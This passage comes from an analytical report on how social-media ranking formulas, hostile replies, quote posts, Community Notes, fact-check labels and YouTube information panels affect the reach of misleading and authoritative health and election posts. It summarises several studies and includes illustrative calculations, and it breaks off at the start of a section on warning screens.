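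404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, who wrote that "angry replies were causing people to see more of that content". Bier said X had responded by giving the reply prediction a "15x boost" on friends' posts, and that this had reduced ragebait (posts that provoke anger) by an order of magnitude, but he gave no data for the reduction. Foreground Digital's list adds 15 points for users who follow each other, which raises the reply weight from 5 to 20, a fourfold increase.

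Bier also said that X no longer favours replies, but it still favours them over reposts and likes. A predicted reply to a stranger's post counts for as much as ten predicted likes. The bonus for mutual follows probably doesn't apply to many posts by health agencies, because an agency rarely follows ordinary users back. It applies to a friend's post about vaccines, whether or not the post is accurate, so an argument between friends now adds four times as much to the score as the same argument under an agency's post.

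Facebook had earlier given comments a similar role. In January 2018 it reworked its feed around what it called "meaningful social interactions", and comments came to count for much more than likes. Facebook wanted to favour conversation between friends and family over passive viewing, but people also comment when they are arguing.

### How replies feed back into reach

Suppose each impression of a post yields r replies on average, and each reply brings g further impressions. If the platform first shows the post N times, the viewers write N·r replies, which bring N·r·g more impressions. Those bring N·(r·g)² more, and so on. As long as r·g is below 1, the total is

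N · (1 + r·g + (r·g)² + …) = N / (1 − r·g)

so the loop multiplies the post's reach by 1/(1 − r·g). With one reply per hundred impressions (r = 0.01), the invented values of g below give:

| Further impressions per reply (g) | r·g | Reach multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 90 | 0.9 | 10 |

A small change in g has little effect when r·g is low but a large effect when r·g is near 1. If r·g were 1 or above, the post would keep spreading until there was no one left to reach. Real posts usually stop spreading much earlier because they age and later viewers tend to be less interested than the first ones.

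The loop enlarges whatever effect an authority boost already has. In the previous section's first worked case, a boost of a million impressions added 319,000 views of counter-content. If r·g is 0.2 and the extra viewers see the same mix of comments, the loop raises that increase to about 399,000. In the case where users had to click to see comments, the boost removed 48,000 views, and the loop would raise the reduction to 60,000. The loop can turn a reduction into an increase only if the extra viewers see more opposing comments than the first ones did, or if the extra impressions displace different posts.

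The loop also works for posts that health agencies oppose, since replies that correct a false claim count toward its score too.

A reply can lead to more impressions in several ways. X's ranking model uses engagement history as an input, according to Li and Gao, so early replies can raise a post's predicted engagement for later viewers. Replying can also affect a user's own feed, since the model learns what kind of post the user responds to. And people can see the reply count, which may make them stop to look at the post.

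Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure*, simulated how early engagement affects a post's later exposure. They gave 1,000 simulated users feeds of up to 12 posts for 30 simulated days. Whenever a user commented or reacted, the program chose the post at random from the feed, so engagement didn't reflect the post's quality or anyone's opinion of it. When the feed ranked posts from the whole platform by popularity, early engagement predicted later exposure almost perfectly. The link was weaker when the feed prioritized accounts the user followed, and it disappeared when the feed recommended posts that similar users had liked. Platforms combine these methods and add others, so the feedback between engagement and exposure is probably weaker there than in the simulation that ranked by popularity alone.

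Displayed counts didn't influence these simulated users. On a real platform, they could strengthen the loop if people join arguments that look busy, which would raise r, the number of replies per impression. Like the score, a displayed count doesn't show how many of the replies were hostile. Counts on individual comments can also mislead. Later readers may have taken the comment with 795 reactions under UNICEF's vaccine post for a widely shared view, although the number partly reflected how many people Facebook had shown it to. A platform could hide the counts without changing its ranking score, and could measure their effect by hiding them for a random group of users.

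### Evidence that X learns from angry replies

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on whether X users get more of what they argue with. It covers the feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024. Participants described their own values and installed a browser extension that recorded their feeds. A language model then rated how strongly each post expressed each of 19 values, including tradition and caring. The researchers could then compare what participants valued with what X promoted from the accounts they already followed.

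Posts from the accounts participants followed matched their values fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. The values that X amplified had a slight negative correlation with participants' values, at −0.15. Participants' likes and reposts also matched their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41, but their replies did not, with correlations of −0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans. Epstein and colleagues suggest a "flywheel" in which users reply to posts that offend their values, the model learns to predict more replies to such posts, and X shows more of them. They think this affects Democrats more because Democrats on X see more content they object to.

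The study supports this explanation only weakly. The engagement analysis used 961 actions by 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues report that 6.8% of engagement was replies, which would be about 65. They also say researchers still need to test the mechanism causally. A preregistered replication again found that amplification matched Republicans' values better than Democrats', but this time the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

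Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the university's own account of the research, overst

ates the result. It says that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the paper found that likes and reposts, which are far more common than replies, went to content that fitted users' values. The narrower claim about replies is still plausible, and Bier's statement supports it more directly because he was describing something X had observed and tried to fix.

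### Opponents' quote posts

Some opponents attack a post by quoting it, which republishes it to their own followers with a comment on top. On X, the predicted chance that a user will quote a post raises that post's score, with a weight of 5.0 since August 2026. The quote post also becomes a separate candidate for the feed, with its own score.

The quote post can score higher than the original because it starts with a friendlier audience. Suppose an activist quotes a health agency to attack it, and the model predicts that a follower of the activist has an 8% chance of liking the quote post, a 2% chance of reposting it and a 0.5% chance of replying. At the 2026 weights, the quote post scores 0.040 + 0.020 + 0.025 = 0.085, more than either post in the earlier example. According to Foreground Digital, X multiplies the score by 0.75 for users who don't follow the activist, so with the same predictions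 it would be 0.064 for them.

Quote posts made up 11% of the posts in the 2024 election data, compared with 23% for original posts and 66% for replies. If their audiences resemble those of other posts in the data, they vary widely in size, since the median post had 17 impressions and the average post had 2,108. Suppose a boost of a million impressions provokes 500 hostile quote posts. They would add 8,500 views of counter-content if each got the median number of impressions, and more than a million if each got the average. The total therefore depends mostly on whether one or two large accounts join in.

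Closing comments won't prevent this. In the previous section's example with closed comments, a single hostile quote post with 50,000 views would cancel the whole reduction.

### Li and Gao's simulation

Li and Gao blame a different part of the score, arguing that X's formula helps unreliable sources because likes and reposts can make up for a lack of replies. They draw on dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow, effortful thinking. They classify likes and reposts as fast because each takes one click, and replies and quote posts as slow because the user has to read something and write a response.

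The researchers classified posts by the websites they linked to, using a list of low-credibility sites and a list of mainstream news outlets. About 2.2% of the election posts linked to a site on either list. Among posts with the same total engagement, low-credibility posts averaged 1.6 replies and 3.7 reposts, while high-credibility posts averaged 2.1 replies and 3.2 reposts. Leaving likes aside, replies made up 33.0% of the engagement on low-credibility posts and 46.4% on high-credibility ones.

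To test how this difference affects ranking, Li and Gao rebuilt X's ranking model on a smaller scale. Their version predicts replies, reposts, likes and quotes from 18 features of the post, its author and the time of day. The simulation combines these predictions into a score using X's 2023 weights, gives each post exposure according to that score, and generates engagement. The simulated exposure was fairly realistic. Low-credibility posts received 22.1% of it, compared with 20.6% of real impressions across the same set of posts.

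Lowering the reply weight means a post gains less from starting an argument, but it did not help credible sources in Li and Gao's simulation. Halving the weight shifted exposure toward low-credibility posts, since high-credibility posts depend more on replies. Li and Gao then tried 2,083 sets of weights, and 74.3% of them also favoured low-credibility posts more than the original weights did. With X's 2026 weights, the balance between the two groups did not change significantly.

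They propose a gate instead:

Gated score = S · σ((S_slow − θ) / s)

S is the ordinary score, and S_slow is the part of it that comes from predicted replies and quotes. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 as S_slow increases, and equals 0.5 when S_slow equals the threshold θ. The platform chooses θ and the value s, which sets how gradually σ rises. A post with few predicted replies loses most of its score, however many likes the model predicts, while one with plenty keeps nearly all of it.

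Low-credibility posts' share of exposure fell by 5.0% with θ at 1 and by 8.1% with θ at 2. Expected engagement did not fall, which would make the gate attractive to a platform. But the top tenth of posts stayed the same, so the gate mainly reordered posts in the middle.

Li and Gao describe this as narrowing a gap between low- and high-credibility posts, but in their data the low-credibility posts already averaged about a third as many impressions, and the gate put them further behind. They argue that these posts would have had even less exposure if the score had required replies, which is a narrower claim than the paper's title, *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, suggests.

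The simulation also has practical limits. It leaves out later rounds of learning, in which the ranking model would adapt to the new feed, and Li and Gao trained their model on far less data than X has. Training data may matter more than the formula. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* argues that two models with different algorithms but the same training data behave much more alike than models trained on different data.

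### Thoughtful replies and pile-ons

The gate helps only if a reply is a sign of a good post. Li and Gao offer some evidence that it is. Longer posts drew relatively more replies, as did posts whose authors had more followers and appeared on more user-made lists of accounts. Posts with many capital letters drew relatively more reposts.

But large accounts also attract opponents, as Miyazaki and Tanaka found in their study of vaccine tweets. A pile-on, in which many opponents reply to the same post, would produce the same pattern that Li and Gao take as a sign of thoughtfulness. The high reply share on posts linking to mainstream news could come from people discussing the news or from people attacking the outlets. Li and Gao's classification is based on how much people replied and doesn't consider what the replies said.

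Writing a reply takes less thought than the theory implies. Few of the comments in Donati and Song's study gave a reason for their position. Li and Gao's rule counts a two-word insult as slow engagement and a repost as fast, even when the user read a long article before reposting it.

The gate widens the disputed post's lead in the earlier example. At the 2023 weights, S_slow is 0.027 for post A and 0.135 for post B, the disputed one. With θ = 0.08 and s = 0.02, which are invented settings chosen to suit these small numbers, the gate multiplies A's score by about 0.07 and B's by about 0.94. A's score falls from 0.062 to 0.004, while B's falls only from 0.150 to 0.141. B's score was 2.4 times A's before the gate and is 34 times A's after it.

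Li and Gao's own checks point to the same problem. They had a language model rate the claims in 400 posts without knowing how credible the linked sites were, and the gate demoted the misleading posts slightly less than the others. They then looked at 851 posts with Community Notes, nearly all of them marked as misleading. These posts relied less on likes and reposts than similar posts without notes, so the gate would also demote them slightly less. This may be because people reply to misleading posts to correct them, though the notes may also change how people reply. Li and Gao conclude that the gate reduces an advantage of low-credibility sources and does not detect misinformation.

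They also argue that the gate would be hard to manipulate because replies take effort to produce. The Facebook case casts doubt on this, since a small number of people wrote much of the anti-vaccine content there.

One possible fix is to add information about the claim to the score. Li and Gao trained a simple classifier on the 400 rated posts and used it to lower the scores of posts that looked misleading. At full strength, this penalty cancelled the gate's effect on posts that depend on instant reactions, but at a low strength, the combined score kept most of that effect and also demoted misleading posts more than others. Because so few posts were rated, this result shows only that the approach can work.

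A platform could also predict friendly and hostile replies separately and give no points for hostile ones. Suppose 80% of the predicted replies to post B are hostile and all those to A are friendly. At the 2026 weights, B then scores 0.010 + 0.005 + 0.010 = 0.025 and ranks below A, which stays at 0.045. People who reply to correct a false post would also no longer increase its reach. However, a post would earn no points for replies containing fair criticism, even when the discussion is worth reading. A negative weight for hostile replies would be riskier, because organised opponents could then push an agency's post down by attacking it.

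### What audits find in engagement-ranked feeds

Audits compare a platform's ranked feed with a simpler one, usually the latest posts from accounts the user follows. They measure the effect of the whole ranking system, so they can't isolate the effect of replies.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, audited Twitter in February 2023 with 806 users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets from the ranked feed and the ten latest from followed accounts, mixed them together and asked the user about each one. Tweets in the ranked feed expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger, and the difference was 0.75 among political tweets. The ranked feed also contained 0.24 standard deviations more hostility toward the other political side. Users slightly preferred the ranked feed's tweets overall,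 but for political tweets they preferred the latest ones from accounts they followed.

These results are consistent with a score that rewards provocation, but likes and reposts could produce them as easily as replies, because people also repost attacks on the other side. Milli and colleagues excluded advertisements, so the audit doesn't cover promoted posts.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant result for authoritative content. In the summer of 2023, a browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that participants would see in each of X's two feeds, one chronological and one ranked. News organisations supplied 26.7% of posts in the chronological feed and 11.3% in the ranked feed, a fall of 58.1% after adjusting for differences between users. Posts by political activists were 27.4% more common in the ranked feed.

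This seems to conflict with Li and Gao's finding that high-credibility posts got more exposure than low-credibility ones. But Li and Gao included posts from anyone who linked to a mainstream outlet, while Gauthier and colleagues counted posts from the outlets' own accounts. News organisations tend to post many times a day, so they make up a large share of any chronological feed. The fall may therefore reflect the removal of routine headlines more than a preference for opponents of the news media.

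Posts in the ranked feed averaged 722 comments and 13,212 likes, compared with 145 comments and 2,781 likes in the chronological feed. Both feeds had between five and six comments per hundred likes. X's ranking evidently favoured popular posts, but these averages give little sign that it picked posts with unusually many comments for their popularity, despite the reply weight of 13.5. The averages depend heavily on a few huge posts and cover all subjects, so they could hide a stronger effect on vaccine or election posts.

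The ranked feed also changed whom people followed. Participants whom the researchers switched from the chronological feed to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. Those switched the other way did not follow fewer activists. So some of the effect of an authority boost, or of a few weeks of hostile posts, can last after it ends because users still follow the accounts they added in the meantime.

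An earlier audit seems to show a direct advantage for unreliable sources. *Evaluating Twitter's Algorithmic Amplification of Low-Credibility Content* (Corsi, 2023) compared tweets from January 2023 that linked to low- and high-credibility sites, after grouping them by engagement and the author's follower count. Low-credibility tweets about COVID-19 had 19.2% more impressions than high-credibility ones, and those about climate change had 95.8% more. Most of the difference came from high-engagement tweets by authors with many followers.

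The comparison is hard to interpret, however. If two tweets have the same engagement and one has twice the impressions, people who saw that tweet engaged half as often, so a ranker that simply rewarded engagement would be unlikely to favour it. Corsi also used only four bands each for engagement and followers. The top engagement band can include tweets with a few hundred likes and tweets with many thousands, so imperfect matching may explain some of the gap.

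Milli and colleagues also tested ranking each tweet by whether the user said they wanted to see more tweets like it, instead of by engagement. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. If vaccine sceptics asked for fewer posts from health agencies, the same method would stop showing them those posts. The agencies would avoid many hostile replies but no longer reach the people they most need to persuade.

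## Fact-check labels and Community Notes on misleading posts

Labels reduce engagement on average, but reduce replies and views much less than reposts, according to studies that estimate what the same posts would have done without a label. A label could still spread a post further in much the same way as hostile replies do. It may make people curious about the disputed claim, lead the poster's supporters to repost it in protest, or start an argument that the ranker counts as interest. Before these studies, this seemed to be happening on Twitter in 2020, when labelled tweets drew more engagement than unlabelled ones.

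### Labelled and blocked tweets in the 2020 US election

Zannettou (2021), in *I Won the Election!*, collected tweets posted in 2020 by 168,126 verified Twitter users and found 2,244 with warning labels, including a few that these users had shared from unverified accounts. More than half of the labels marked a claim about election fraud as disputed. Labelled tweets had more engagement than unlabelled ones.

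Zannettou warned that the higher engagement on labelled tweets was probably a selection effect, since Twitter seemed to prioritize high-engagement tweets when choosing what to label, and the study did not account for when each label appeared. The engagement also included a good deal of opposition. The data contained 16,571 quotes of labelled tweets, and people who interacted with labelled tweets most often debunked the claim, mocked the author or repeated the claim.

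*Twitter flagged Donald Trump's tweets with election misinformation* (Sanderson et al., 2021) removes differences between authors by examining only Trump's tweets, from November 1, 2020 until Twitter suspended his account on January 8, 2021. The study compares tweets that Twitter left alone, labelled, or covered with a warning while blocking retweets, replies and likes. The labelled tweets and those left alone gained retweets at similar rates for about two hours. After that, the labelled tweets kept spreading for longer and ended up with the most likes.

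The later divergence could mean that labels attracted attention, or that the labelled tweets would have lasted longer anyway because they were mostly about the election result, which stayed in the news for weeks. Sanderson and colleagues say their data can't distinguish a selection effect from a causal one, and that the labelled tweets might have spread even further without labels.

Blocking had a clearer effect on Twitter. The platform blocked messages within an hour on average, and retweets then stopped almost completely. But the same messages still spread on other platforms. On Facebook, people posted the blocked messages more often than the others, on pages with more subscribers, and the posts got more engagement. On Reddit, the blocked messages appeared more often and in communities with over five times as many subscribers. Instagram users also posted them more often, but those posts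 got the least engagement of the three groups.

People may have reposted the messages elsewhere because Twitter had blocked them, either as a substitute or in protest. The messages may also have been more popular to begin with. Sanderson and colleagues couldn't tell which, but they found that the tweets Twitter went on to block gained retweets faster in the first hour than either of the other groups, which suggests that popularity was at least part of the explanation.

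### Estimating what a post would have done without a note

Community Notes provide better evidence because X publishes data on every proposed note, including the many that never get enough support from raters to be displayed. Researchers can therefore compare posts shown with a note to posts that someone considered misleading but that were never shown with one.

Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, followed 40,078 such posts between March and June 2023, recording their engagement every five minutes. X attached notes to 6,757 of them. For each of these posts, the researchers built a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of posts without notes whose earlier engagement matches that of the noted post:

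Estimated count without a note = Σⱼ vⱼ · Yⱼ

Here Yⱼ is the count for comparison post j, and vⱼ is its weight, which can't be negative. A computer chooses the weights to make the average follow the noted post as closely as possible before the note arrives, on views, replies, likes, reposts, the author's followers and the shape of the reposting chains. Any gap between the two after the note arrives is the note's estimated effect.

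In this invented example, two comparison posts get equal weight, and the note arrives three hours after posting.

| Hours since posting | Reposts of post A | Reposts of post B | Synthetic control | Noted post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 3 | 5,000 | 7,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| 51 | 8,000 | 12,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 |

The noted post gains 2,000 reposts after the note, where the synthetic control gains 4,000. The note has therefore cut later growth by 50% but the total by only 20%, since most of the reposts came before it. Slaughter and colleagues report both measures, 48 hours after the note:

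| Measure | Average without a note (estimated) | Average with a note | Change in growth after the note | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reposts | 2,234 | 1,975 | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | 16,089 | 13,955 | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | 2,270 | 2,112 | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | 2.89 million | 2.73 million | −13.5% | −5.5% |

On average, then, notes did not cause an exposure backfire. The average noted post lost about 160,000 views.

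The method assumes that, without the note, the noted post would have kept resembling the comparison posts. Raters rejected or ignored the notes proposed for the comparison posts, perhaps because those posts were less clearly false, so the assumption could be wrong. Slaughter and colleagues repeated the analysis using only comparison posts whose proposed notes had scored well, and again after also matching posts on their text. Neither change altered the conclusions.

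In a larger study, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media* (2024), Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues used a different method and also found that notes reduced later reposts, by 62.0% on average. They gathered 237,677 posts for which users had written notes, matched posts that displayed a note with similar posts that did not, and compared how reposting changed in the two groups once the notes appeared. This difference-in-differences design assumes that reposting would have followed parallel trends in both groups without the notes. The reduction grew from 38.6% in the first hour to 68.2% in the twelfth.

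The two estimates are closer when they cover the same months. Chuai and colleagues found that notes became more effective over time, cutting reposts by about 25% in the programme's first two months and by 70.5% after 21 months. They estimated a reduction of between 46% and 55% for March to June 2023, the months that Slaughter and colleagues studied.

In the same data, posts with displayed notes had a median of 432 reposts in their first 36 hours, compared with 258 for posts without them. Zannettou found the same pattern for labels on Twitter. Comparing only the two medians would suggest that notes increase reposting by two-thirds, but their estimated effect is a large reduction.

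X has also run a randomised test, which avoids the matching problem. Users who saw notes were 25–34% less likely to like or share the posts, according to a review by Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2025), *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*. The test measured individual decisions, but total reposts can fall by more, because each person who doesn't repost also prevents any reposts by their followers. Consistent with this, Slaughter and colleagues found that noted posts had shorter reposting chains than synthetic controls that grew by a similar amount. This suggests that notes discouraged people who saw the post through someone else's repost more than people who got it directly from the author.

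### Late notes and small lifetime effects

A note can only affect what happens after it appears. If a note reduces later growth by a proportion r, and a share s of the total would have come after the note, it reduces the total by r·s. For reposts, Slaughter and colleagues' averages are a 46.1% reduction after the note and an 11.6% reduction in the total, which imply that s is 11.6/46.1, or about 25%. For views, s is about 41%.

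The effect on the total therefore shrinks quickly with delay. Slaughter and colleagues divided the noted posts into four equal groups by how long the note took:

| Time from post to note | Change in later reposts | Change in total reposts |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | −49.6% | −24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | −44.1% | −12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | −38.8% | −4.3% |
| Over 47 hours | −6.2% | −0.1% |

The change in later reposts is fairly similar across the first three groups, but the change in total reposts falls by more than four-fifths. Adding a note a day earlier would help much more than making it more persuasive.

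Most notes arrive in the middle of this range or later. In the larger study by Chuai and colleagues, the median delay was 18.1 hours, but noted posts got half of their first 36 hours' reposts within 6.25 hours on average. Notes on health posts take about as long. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) examined about 30,000 of them and found that the first note took a median of 10.4 hours to write and another 7.2 hours to rate. 87.9% of the notes never got enough votes to decide whether they were helpful.

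Delay also helps to explain why *Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* (Chuai, Tian and colleagues, 2023) found no benefit. The study compared tweets from before and after X made notes visible to all US users in October 2022. After the change, misleading tweets with helpful notes got 35.5% fewer retweets, relative to misleading tweets whose notes X did not display. A placebo test applied the same comparison to tweets that note writers considered accurate, and retweets fell by 39.5% even though those tweets displayed no note. Something other than the notes therefore probably caused both drops.

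The researchers then compared misleading tweets whose notes scored just above the helpfulness threshold with those whose notes scored just below it, and again found no significant reduction. After the worldwide launch, notes in this early period took an average of 2.23 days to appear. The fastest took 80 minutes, about as long as a typical tweet takes to get half its views.

These results are compatible with the later ones. The roll-out study had only final totals, so it couldn't isolate what happened after each note appeared. Its estimates were also imprecise (the 95% confidence interval around the 35.5% reduction ran from 11.4% to 53.1%), so it could easily have missed a 12% reduction in total reposts like the one Slaughter and colleagues found.

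Ordinary users' replies correct misleading posts much faster than Community Notes do. Mohammadi and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 2.2 million posts in which 99.3% of the misleading ones had a debunking reply within two hours, while notes took 24.29 hours on average. But unlike notes, these replies can raise the post's ranking score.

Notes may also reduce exposure by leading users to delete their posts. In the study by Chuai and colleagues, users deleted 17.3% of posts with displayed notes and 9.8% of posts without them. However, *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found no detectable change in what users posted after being corrected.

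### Posts that gained views after a note

Notes can make some posts spread further even if they reduce spread on average. Slaughter and colleagues estimate that notes increased views for 43.0% of noted posts and reposts for 33.0%. Some of these increases are probably estimation errors, since predictions from a synthetic control are never perfect and a note with no effect would seem to increase views about half the time. The median estimated gain was about 35,000 views, compared with a median loss of 110,000.

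Notes added more than 47 hours after a post show the clearest sign of an exposure backfire. Views then grew 13.6% more than expected and replies 27.0% more, while likes grew 22.2% less and reposts 6.2% less. Slaughter and colleagues suggest that notes can draw attention to old posts without increasing support for them. The extra exposure is probably small, because most old posts have few views left to gain. If 5% of a post's views were still to come, a 13.6% increase in those views would raise its total by 0.7%.

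There is weaker evidence of the same effect for obscure posts. Among the quarter of posts with the fewest reposts before the note, the note added one repost on average, with a 95% confidence interval from −10 to 13, so the effect could be a small increase or a small decrease. Mohammadi and colleagues cite earlier research finding that users with few followers often gain followers after receiving a note. This could raise the audience for their later posts even if the noted post itself spreads less. Another study in the same review found that notes had little effect on authors' follower counts overall.

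Slaughter and colleagues also observed a slight rise in views immediately after X's data recorded a note as helpful. The rise probably came from Community Notes volunteers rather than from public curiosity about the note. In early 2023, the public usually couldn't see a note under a post until about an hour after the recorded time. During that hour, the post appeared in a "Rated Helpful" tab on the Community Notes website, which volunteers visit often. Replies, likes and reposts did not start to fall noticeably until about an hour after the recorded time, as one would expect if the note caused the fall.

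Wording may influence how much attention a noted post gets. Notes that a ten-year-old could read were associated with a 47.4% reduction in later reposts, compared with 38.8% for notes written above a tenth-grade level. But the simpler notes were associated with smaller reductions in views. Slaughter and colleagues think readers may treat a confusing note as a warning and scroll past, but stop to read a clear one and then decide not to share the post. If so, the clearest notes would reduce endorsement the most but exposure the least. These are only associations, because people write different kinds of notes for different kinds of posts.

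### Fewer replies, but angrier ones

Replies fell by 21.9% after a note, less than half as much as likes and reposts. This matters for ranking because X gave a reply 13.5 times the weight of a repost in 2023. Slaughter and colleagues' averages allow a rough estimate of how the note would change a score that used those weights:

| Action | Expected after the note's arrival if there were no note | Lost because of the note | Weight | Points expected | Points lost |
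|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 721 | 158 | 13.5 | 9,734 | 2,133 |
| Likes | 4,839 | 2,134 | 0.5 | 2,420 | 1,067 |
| Reposts | 562 | 259 | 1.0 | 562 | 259 |
| Total | | | | 12,716 | 3,459 |

The post loses 3,459 of 12,716 points, or about 27%, although its reposts fall by 46%. With the reply weight of 5.0 that X adopted in 2026, the loss would be about 32%.

These figures overstate how much a note lowers the score for any one viewer, since engagement fell partly because fewer people saw the post. Views fell by 13.5%, so points per view fell by only about 16% at the 2023 weights. A note that persuades over a third of would-be reposters not to share may therefore barely change the score, because people keep replying.

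This example is illustrative and doesn't measure X's actual ranking. X's model predicts how each viewer will respond instead of using past totals, and it may be slow to adjust when people's behavior changes. The real score also includes actions missing from the table, such as reports and quote posts. If notes make people more likely to report a post, its score could fall much further.

Replies to misleading posts tend to be angrier after a note appears. Chuai, Lenzini and colleagues (2025), in *Community Fact-Checks Trigger Moral Outrage in Replies to Misleading Posts*, collected 2.2 million replies to 1,841 posts that had received notes. They used a language model to estimate the probability that each reply expressed various emotions, then looked for a sudden change when the note appeared, comparing the 16 hours before it with the 16 hours after. Anger rose by 13.2%, disgust by 4.7% and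 moral outrage by 16.0%. They measured moral outrage by multiplying the anger and disgust scores, so a reply needed some of both to score highly.

The changes are modest in absolute terms, with the average anger score rising from 0.154 to 0.174 on a scale from 0 to 1. Replies also became less frequent. If the 21.9% reduction applied to these posts too, notes would have reduced the total anger under them by about 12% (0.781 × 1.132 = 0.884), even though the average reply became angrier.

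Chuai and colleagues found little sign that the anger came from the author's supporters objecting to the note. They took 100 random posts and read the reply with the highest outrage score under each one after the note appeared. All 100 replies attacked the post or its author. Only 0.6% of all replies after a note mentioned it, and those showed less outrage than the rest. The search covered only the phrases "community note" and "CN", so it would have missed complaints about "fact-checkers", but the hand-checked replies also suggest that the anger wasn't aimed at the note.

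The anger under a noted post seems to come mostly from people who accept the correction. That is a good sign for what readers believe, but their angry replies still add to the post's ranking score. Chuai and colleagues suggest that platforms could temporarily freeze a post once it receives a helpful note. A freeze would stop new replies from raising the score, but it would also stop people from adding better evidence or defending a post that the note had wrongly corrected.

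### YouTube's labels and information panels

A label can also describe the source instead of the claim. On February 2, 2018, YouTube began telling US viewers when a news channel received government or public funding. In *Look Who's Watching*, Bradshaw, Elswah and Perini (2023) used 8,071 comments to compare 88 videos that five state-funded channels uploaded in the three days before and after the change.

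| Channel | Critical comments before | Critical comments after |
|---|---|---|
| RT (Russia) | 19.6% | 16.1% |
| Al Jazeera English (Qatar) | 34.6% | 25.4% |
| CGTN (China) | 25.7% | 28.0% |
| Voice of America (US) | 34.2% | 34.7% |
| TRT World (Turkey) | 27.9% | 44.8% |

For RT, the odds that a comment criticised the channel itself fell by about 70%, and likes fell from 18.4 to 7.1 per thousand views. Bradshaw and colleagues suggest that casual viewers may have stopped liking the videos once they learned who paid for them, while loyal viewers, who comment more, defended the channel or dismissed the label. TRT World was less well known as a state broadcaster, so the label may have told its viewers something new.

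This explanation is plausible but hard to test with the data. The videos from before and after the change covered different news, and there was no unlabelled channel to show how comments would have changed without the label. Many commenters may also have lived outside the United States and never seen the label. Al Jazeera's comments became less critical too, and Bradshaw and colleagues attribute that to how political the videos were, not to the label. This could also partly explain the change in RT's comments.

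YouTube also attaches information panels to searches and videos on subjects prone to misinformation. Each panel contains a short text from a source such as the WHO or Wikipedia, usually with a link. The panel gives authoritative content a small boost but includes no verdict on whether the video is wrong.

YouTube's panels often fail to appear. Godinez and Mustafaraj (2024), in *YouTube and Conspiracy Theories*, asked 309 Americans what they would type to look up conspiracy theories, then ran the resulting 620 searches from 14 locations on 16 dates. Only 16.63% of the results pages had a panel, and a keyword that triggered one in one search did not always do so in another.

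Science Feedback's *Use of information panels on YouTube videos containing misinformation* examined 940 videos that fact-checkers had found to contain misinformation. A panel appeared on 350 (37%). Of 100 sampled videos without one, 26 covered subjects for which YouTube already had a suitable panel. The panels were also very general. A video claiming that vaccines were part of a global plot might carry the same WHO link as an accurate video about vaccine trials, so viewers couldn't use the panel to tell the two apart.

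The videos with panels had only 15% of the sample's 1.1 billion views, or about 470,000 views per video, compared with 1.6 million per video without a panel. The panels may not have caused this difference, because YouTube assigns them by subject. Almost all of the panels in the sample concerned COVID-19 or climate change, and videos on other subjects may have been more popular. Selection, which made Twitter's labels look harmful, could make these panels look helpful.

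Neither study measured how the panels affected viewers. YouTube reported more than 4 billion panel views in the European Union in the first half of 2023, but it did not say how often people clicked on them, although the EU's voluntary code on disinformation calls for that figure. Without it, we can't tell whether people follow the panels to authoritative sources or ignore them, as Science Feedback suspects.

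### Effects on posts without labels

If a platform labels some false posts, users may take a missing label as a sign that a post is true. Pennycook and colleagues called this the implied truth effect. Bradshaw and colleagues describe their experiment, published in 2020, in which people were more likely to believe unlabelled false stories when other stories carried warnings. Clayton and colleagues did not find this effect in an earlier experiment. Their participants believed unlabelled false headlines as much as before, but became less likely to believe true ones.

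Whether the implied truth effect outweighs the benefit of labelling depends on how many false posts get a label. Let f be the share of false posts with labels, a the reduction in belief when people see a labelled post, and b the increase in belief when they see an unlabelled false one. If all the posts have equal audiences, the average change in belief is

(1 − f)·b − f·a

Suppose a label reduces belief by 20 percentage points. If half of all false posts have labels, the implied truth effect would have to reach 20 points to cancel the benefit. If only a tenth have labels, 2.2 points would be enough.

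Coverage on X is closer to the second case. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a study in which 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never displayed any. Many of those posts may have been accurate, but many false posts never get a proposed note. However, X users see so many posts without notes that they may not infer anything from a missing one. Slaughter and colleagues could not test whether users do, because their method estimates effects only on posts that received notes. A platform could test it by hiding all notes from a random group of users and asking both groups about false posts that never had notes.

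The effect may also depend on whether the label gives a verdict. Facebook began marking false stories as "disputed" in 2016, and in 2017 it replaced the flag with a box of related articles that put fact-checks below the story. Experiments reviewed by Bradshaw and colleagues found that "disputed" flags modestly reduced belief in false stories when people saw the flag first, but did little for people who had already read the claim. A box of related articles looks less like a verdict, so people may be less likely to trust a story because it lacks one, though none of these studies tested that.

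Related articles may also suit some claims better than others. Mohammadi and colleagues report that Kankham and Hou (2024) found Community Notes more effective against rumours people hoped were true, and related articles more effective against rumours that frightened people. Many false claims about vaccine injuries are frightening.

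## Warning screens, blocked posts and removals

A warning screen can deter people by requiring an extra click, but it also shows them that the platform has hidden something. Reddit puts "quarantined" communities behind a click-through warning and also keeps them out of search results and recommendations, as Karami describes.

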